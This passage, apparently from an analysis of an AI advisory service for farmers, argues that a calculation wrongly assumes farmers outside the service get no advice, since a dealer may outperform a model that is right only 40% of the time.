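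The calculation assumes that farmers outside the service get no advice, but some would ask a dealer. The dealer's advice may be better or worse than a doubtful draft. When the model has only a 40% chance of being right, even a dealer with something to sell doesn't have to be very good to do better.
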